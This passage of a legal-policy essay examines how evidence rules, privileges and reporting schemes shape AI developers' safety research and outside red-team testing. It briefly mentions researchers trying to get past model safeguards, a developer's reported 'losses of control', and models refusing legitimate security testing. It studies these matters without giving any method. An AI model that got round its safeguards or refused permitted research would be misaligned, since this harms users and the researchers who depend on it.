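The protection is weaker for a product that injures people over several months, because the rule covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If a developer patches a chatbot on 1 March to stop it giving dangerous advice, and the patch only partly works, someone hurt in April can use the patch to prove negligence, although someone hurt in February cannot.

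Developers also update their models for reasons unrelated to any accident, and federal courts disagree about whether the rule covers such changes. In *Limiting Limited Liability*, McQuillan (2023) contrasts a trial judge, who required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure, with an appeals court, which considered the company's motive irrelevant. She favours requiring a connection. Without that requirement, a developer could keep out evidence of almost any later improvement that would have made the injury less likely.

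State courts, where many chatbot cases are pending, have their own evidence rules. An article from about 2000 on the Colorado case *Forma Scientific v. BioSera* counted 16 states that admitted evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases and eight that excluded it. The count is old, but it suggests that a developer sued over a defective product may not be able to rely on the federal approach in state court.

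Rule 407 protects research much less than repairs. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* (2017), a case about a rail car accident, a federal judge in Louisiana considered a report that the injured man's employer had written two days after the accident. He excluded its list of seven corrective actions but not its account of the cause, because an investigation does not by itself make an accident less likely. A federal court in Hawaii made the same distinction in *Rigsbee v. City and County of Honolulu* (2019), about a report on a death in the line of duty. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas has excluded a company's whole post-accident investigation, so a developer cannot be sure what a jury will see.

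The rule may not change behaviour much even for repairs. *Rationale*, a commentary on it, suggests that a lawyer would tell the owner of a dangerous building to repair it anyway, because the accident has put the owner on notice. The next victim would have a much stronger case if the owner had done nothing.

### A disputed privilege for self-criticism

Rule 407 limits what the jury hears, but the plaintiff's lawyers can still read the documents unless a privilege lets the defendant withhold them. In 1970 a federal court in Washington, D.C., protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about improving care, and companies have since argued for a general privilege for "self-critical analysis".

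In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the privilege of self-critical analysis does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on the deck, and he blamed oil leaking from a defective fitting. The company gave him only heavily edited extracts from the minutes of the ship's safety committee, and he lost at trial. The appeals court ordered a new trial.

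The judges thought companies would keep doing these reviews because the reviews prevent accidents and lawsuits and protect a company's reputation. They pointed out that carmakers had continued to test their cars even after a Ford memo about the cost of safety exposed the company to enormous punitive damages.

This reasoning is persuasive for a leaking fitting, which a cruise company has to find to keep its crew from falling, but less so for research a company can do without, such as a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier.

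The Ninth Circuit treated investigations after an accident differently, because people are more likely to hold back when they already expect a lawsuit. It did not disagree with a 1987 decision protecting the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report. In *Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018), a federal court in Massachusetts applied the privilege to a review of a ship collision, but quoted an earlier ruling that anyone claiming it "bears a heavy burden". Such privileges survive mostly in medicine, according to *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers*, a commentary by the law firm McGuireWoods.

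A privilege this uncertain would do little for AI safety research. An engineer deciding whether to write a candid memo cannot know how a judge will rule on it years later, and under *Dowling* a memo about testing before release would probably get no protection. The courts that recognise the privilege require the company to have kept the document confidential. A developer might therefore lose the protection by sharing its findings with competitors, which is often the most useful thing it could do with them.

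A more dependable alternative is for companies to put lawyers in charge of the investigation. DLA Piper's *Sixth Circuit upholds attorney-client privilege and work product protection* (2025) describes a ruling that FirstEnergy, an Ohio energy company, did not have to hand over documents from its internal investigations, even though it had used the results to make business decisions. For an AI developer, the drawback is that lawyers may limit which engineers can read the analysis.

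### What hospitals can keep confidential

Congress created a clearer privilege for health care in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can choose to report errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses the reports and advises its members. The hospital's reports and analyses become "patient safety work product", which plaintiffs generally cannot obtain or use in court, even if state law would allow it.

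The Act does not protect medical records, bills or other original records, and a hospital cannot make an existing document secret by sending a copy to the organisation. So in principle a patient can still learn what happened to her, though she cannot read the hospital's conclusions about it.

The Supreme Court of Kentucky applied this division in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025). A patient who fell during her hospital stay sought both the incident report and the hospital's later analysis of the cause. According to Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports*, the court held that she could have the incident report, because state rules required the hospital to write it, but not the analysis. It refused to make an exception for facts in the analysis, even if the patient could not find them in her medical record. The privilege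 can therefore keep facts from a patient when the hospital records them only in its analysis.

The Act does not appear to have transformed hospital safety. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), concluded that the scheme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally. About a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2018, compared with 27% in 2008. Another HHS OIG report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals' own systems missed half of the harm. Legal protection cannot help a hospital learn from events that its staff never recognised as harm. The report also found that hospitals investigated few of the events they did record.

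Distrust is another problem. Some HHS OIG interviewees said the privilege had encouraged hospitals to take part, but others said hospitals did not trust it to hold up in court, partly because state courts interpret the Act differently. The interviews covered only five patient safety organisations and four hospitals, so they are weak evidence of how common these doubts are. In 2022, only three of the 44 patient safety organisations working with hospitals sent data to the national database. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one organisation said it collected 500,000 a year.

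An equivalent law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why a model failed, provided the developer sent the analysis to an independent safety body. Plaintiffs could still obtain the model's conversation logs and original test results, as they can medical records. Following *Kitchen*, they could also obtain the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

### What pilots can report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

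The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA staff remove identifying details, then publish the reports and alert the industry to hazards.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, and a few other conditions hold. The scheme does not protect an airline from lawsuits by injured passengers, and flight recordings and maintenance logs remain available as evidence.

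NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme has received more than two million reports, probably far more than pilots would have sent to the FAA. Nobody can say how many accidents the scheme has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is.

AI developers resemble the airlines of 1974 in that a flaw one company finds may well exist in its competitors' models. But anonymity would be harder to preserve because there are only a handful of leading developers. Kolt and colleagues point out that readers may be able to identify a company from the tests it describes. They suggest removing names from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, and giving governments the full versions.

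Developers' willingness to disclose would also depend on who receives the information. OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office about more than 80 losses of control, and the state then cited them in its lawsuit. A state investigating a possible violation is entitled to ask for such information, but other developers are unlikely to volunteer theirs to an office that might sue them. Under SB 53, incident reports already go to a separate office, California's Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General brings the cases. However, the state has not promised to keep what the Office of Emergency Services learns out of court.

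### People who test models from outside

Independent researchers also find dangerous flaws, but the company whose product they test may threaten them. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) summarises a study of seven leading developers' policies, none of which fully protected outside safety testing. Terms of service often prohibited researchers from trying to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers who tried could lose their accounts or, in theory, be sued under laws against hacking and breaking copyright protections. In its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

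Klyman and colleagues propose two kinds of safe harbor. In a legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. According to the brief, OpenAI extended its legal protection to some safety research after an early draft of the study. But some companies' promises protected researchers less than they seemed to, because the company kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. An outside reviewer would be more credible.

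These safe harbors are easier to justify than a privilege for developers because they take nothing away from victims. A researcher who publishes a flaw gives injured people more evidence, and a criminal cannot claim the protection by labeling an attack as research.

Researchers also need to know where to send what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymity, and recipients rarely passed reports on. Only one system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be a crime for a researcher even to possess. After consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the team built a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers and public databases.

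FLARE-AI does not protect anyone from a lawsuit, but it could affect lawsuits because a developer that has received a clear report of a flaw can hardly argue that it did not know. A single form notifies every affected company on the same day. Users benefit if the companies act on the report, and if they do not, plaintiffs could use it to show that the companies knew about the flaw.

The new state laws may make AI companies less willing to help outside security researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reviews ten measures in seven states and finds that none makes researchers liable or protects them. The laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. Because a developer cannot easily tell an attacker's request from that of someone hired to test a company's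 defences, the cautious course is to refuse both.

The post acknowledges that the effect is an inference, since no statute orders companies to block such requests and companies were already blocking them. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused to help, and its staff had to use an open model on their own computers. The post mainly warns that the laws give companies a reason never to relax these filters. It discusses people who use AI to test other software, but a researcher trying to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon also looks much like a criminal.

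One proposed remedy is a provision stating that the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the researcher has permission to test. Connecticut partly achieves this by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation. Federal protection is limited. Prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but it gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court.

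### When confidentiality hides a danger

The main objection to protecting developers' own research is that a company could use the protection to conceal a danger from the people it is hurting. In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit warned that a privilege for product safety reviews would put a "nearly insurmountable barrier" in front of plaintiffs seeking punitive damages. It would also obstruct claims that a manufacturer fraudulently hid what it knew, like those brought against cigarette makers. Patient advocates told the HHS inspector general's office that hospitals may already be reporting some errors only to keep them from families, though the office did not establish that this happens.

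A legislature could reduce the danger by protecting only the company's analysis, requiring it to report the hazard, and withdrawing the protection if it leaves the hazard in place. Suppose a state adopted such a rule. Plaintiffs could not obtain or use a developer's analysis of a hazard if the developer:

1. reported the hazard within 15 days to a safety office that has no power to sue;
2. told affected users about it;
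3. fixed it, or blocked the dangerous use, within 30 days;
4. kept the original logs and test records and gave them to plaintiffs on request.

In another version of the example, the researcher who notices her company's chatbot recommending adult doses of a painkiller for small children tells her manager on 1 March. The company reports the problem on 5 March, messages parents who may have received a wrong dose, and adds an instruction that sends such questions to a pharmacist. A team then investigates and concludes that the company should have caught the fault before release, but testers had dropped the questions about children to meet a deadline.

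By then, ten children have suffered liver damage. Their families can obtain the conversations, the researcher's first note and the original test records. An expert can see from these that nobody tested questions about children, but the families cannot obtain the team's conclusion about why. To avoid the problem in *Kitchen*, the law should also let the families question the testers under oath. Otherwise, a fact could stay secret merely because the company recorded it only in its analysis.

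Suppose ten families each have $1 million in damages, and their chance of proving carelessness is 20% without the company's analysis of what went wrong and 60% with it. If the families can use the analysis in court, writing it raises the company's expected payments from $2 million to $6 million, so a lawyer might advise against it. A privilege that keeps the analysis out of court would hold the expected payments at $2 million, so the company could find out what went wrong without increasing them.

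If the company left the chatbot unchanged until 10 April, it would lose the protection. All ten families could then use the analysis, as could the family of a child harmed in April. Missing the deadline would therefore put $4 million at stake, besides the cost of any further injuries.

The messages to parents need protection too, at least in some states. Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser is admissible to prove the defect. If courts treated the chatbot as a product, customers in Texas could use a developer's warning as evidence against it. Because a developer has users in every state, a federal law that overrides such rules, as the 2005 Act does for hospitals, would be more useful than a law in one state.

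The rule does less to encourage research before a release. In the earlier example, an engineer's memo made it too risky to skip a study, which left the company $1 million worse off. Conditional protection does not change this, because a company that ignored the memo would lose the protection. An unconditional privilege would remove the penalty for writing the memo, but the company could then ignore it.

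If the company would have written the analysis anyway, this protection costs families $4 million in expected compensation and gives the public no new knowledge. If fear of lawsuits would otherwise have stopped the analysis, the families lose nothing, because they would have had no analysis to use, and other children may be safer. A legislature could also make the protection conditional on the company paying injured users' medical costs, whether or not it was careless. Liver treatment for ten children would probably cost the company less than it would save by keeping the analysis out of court.
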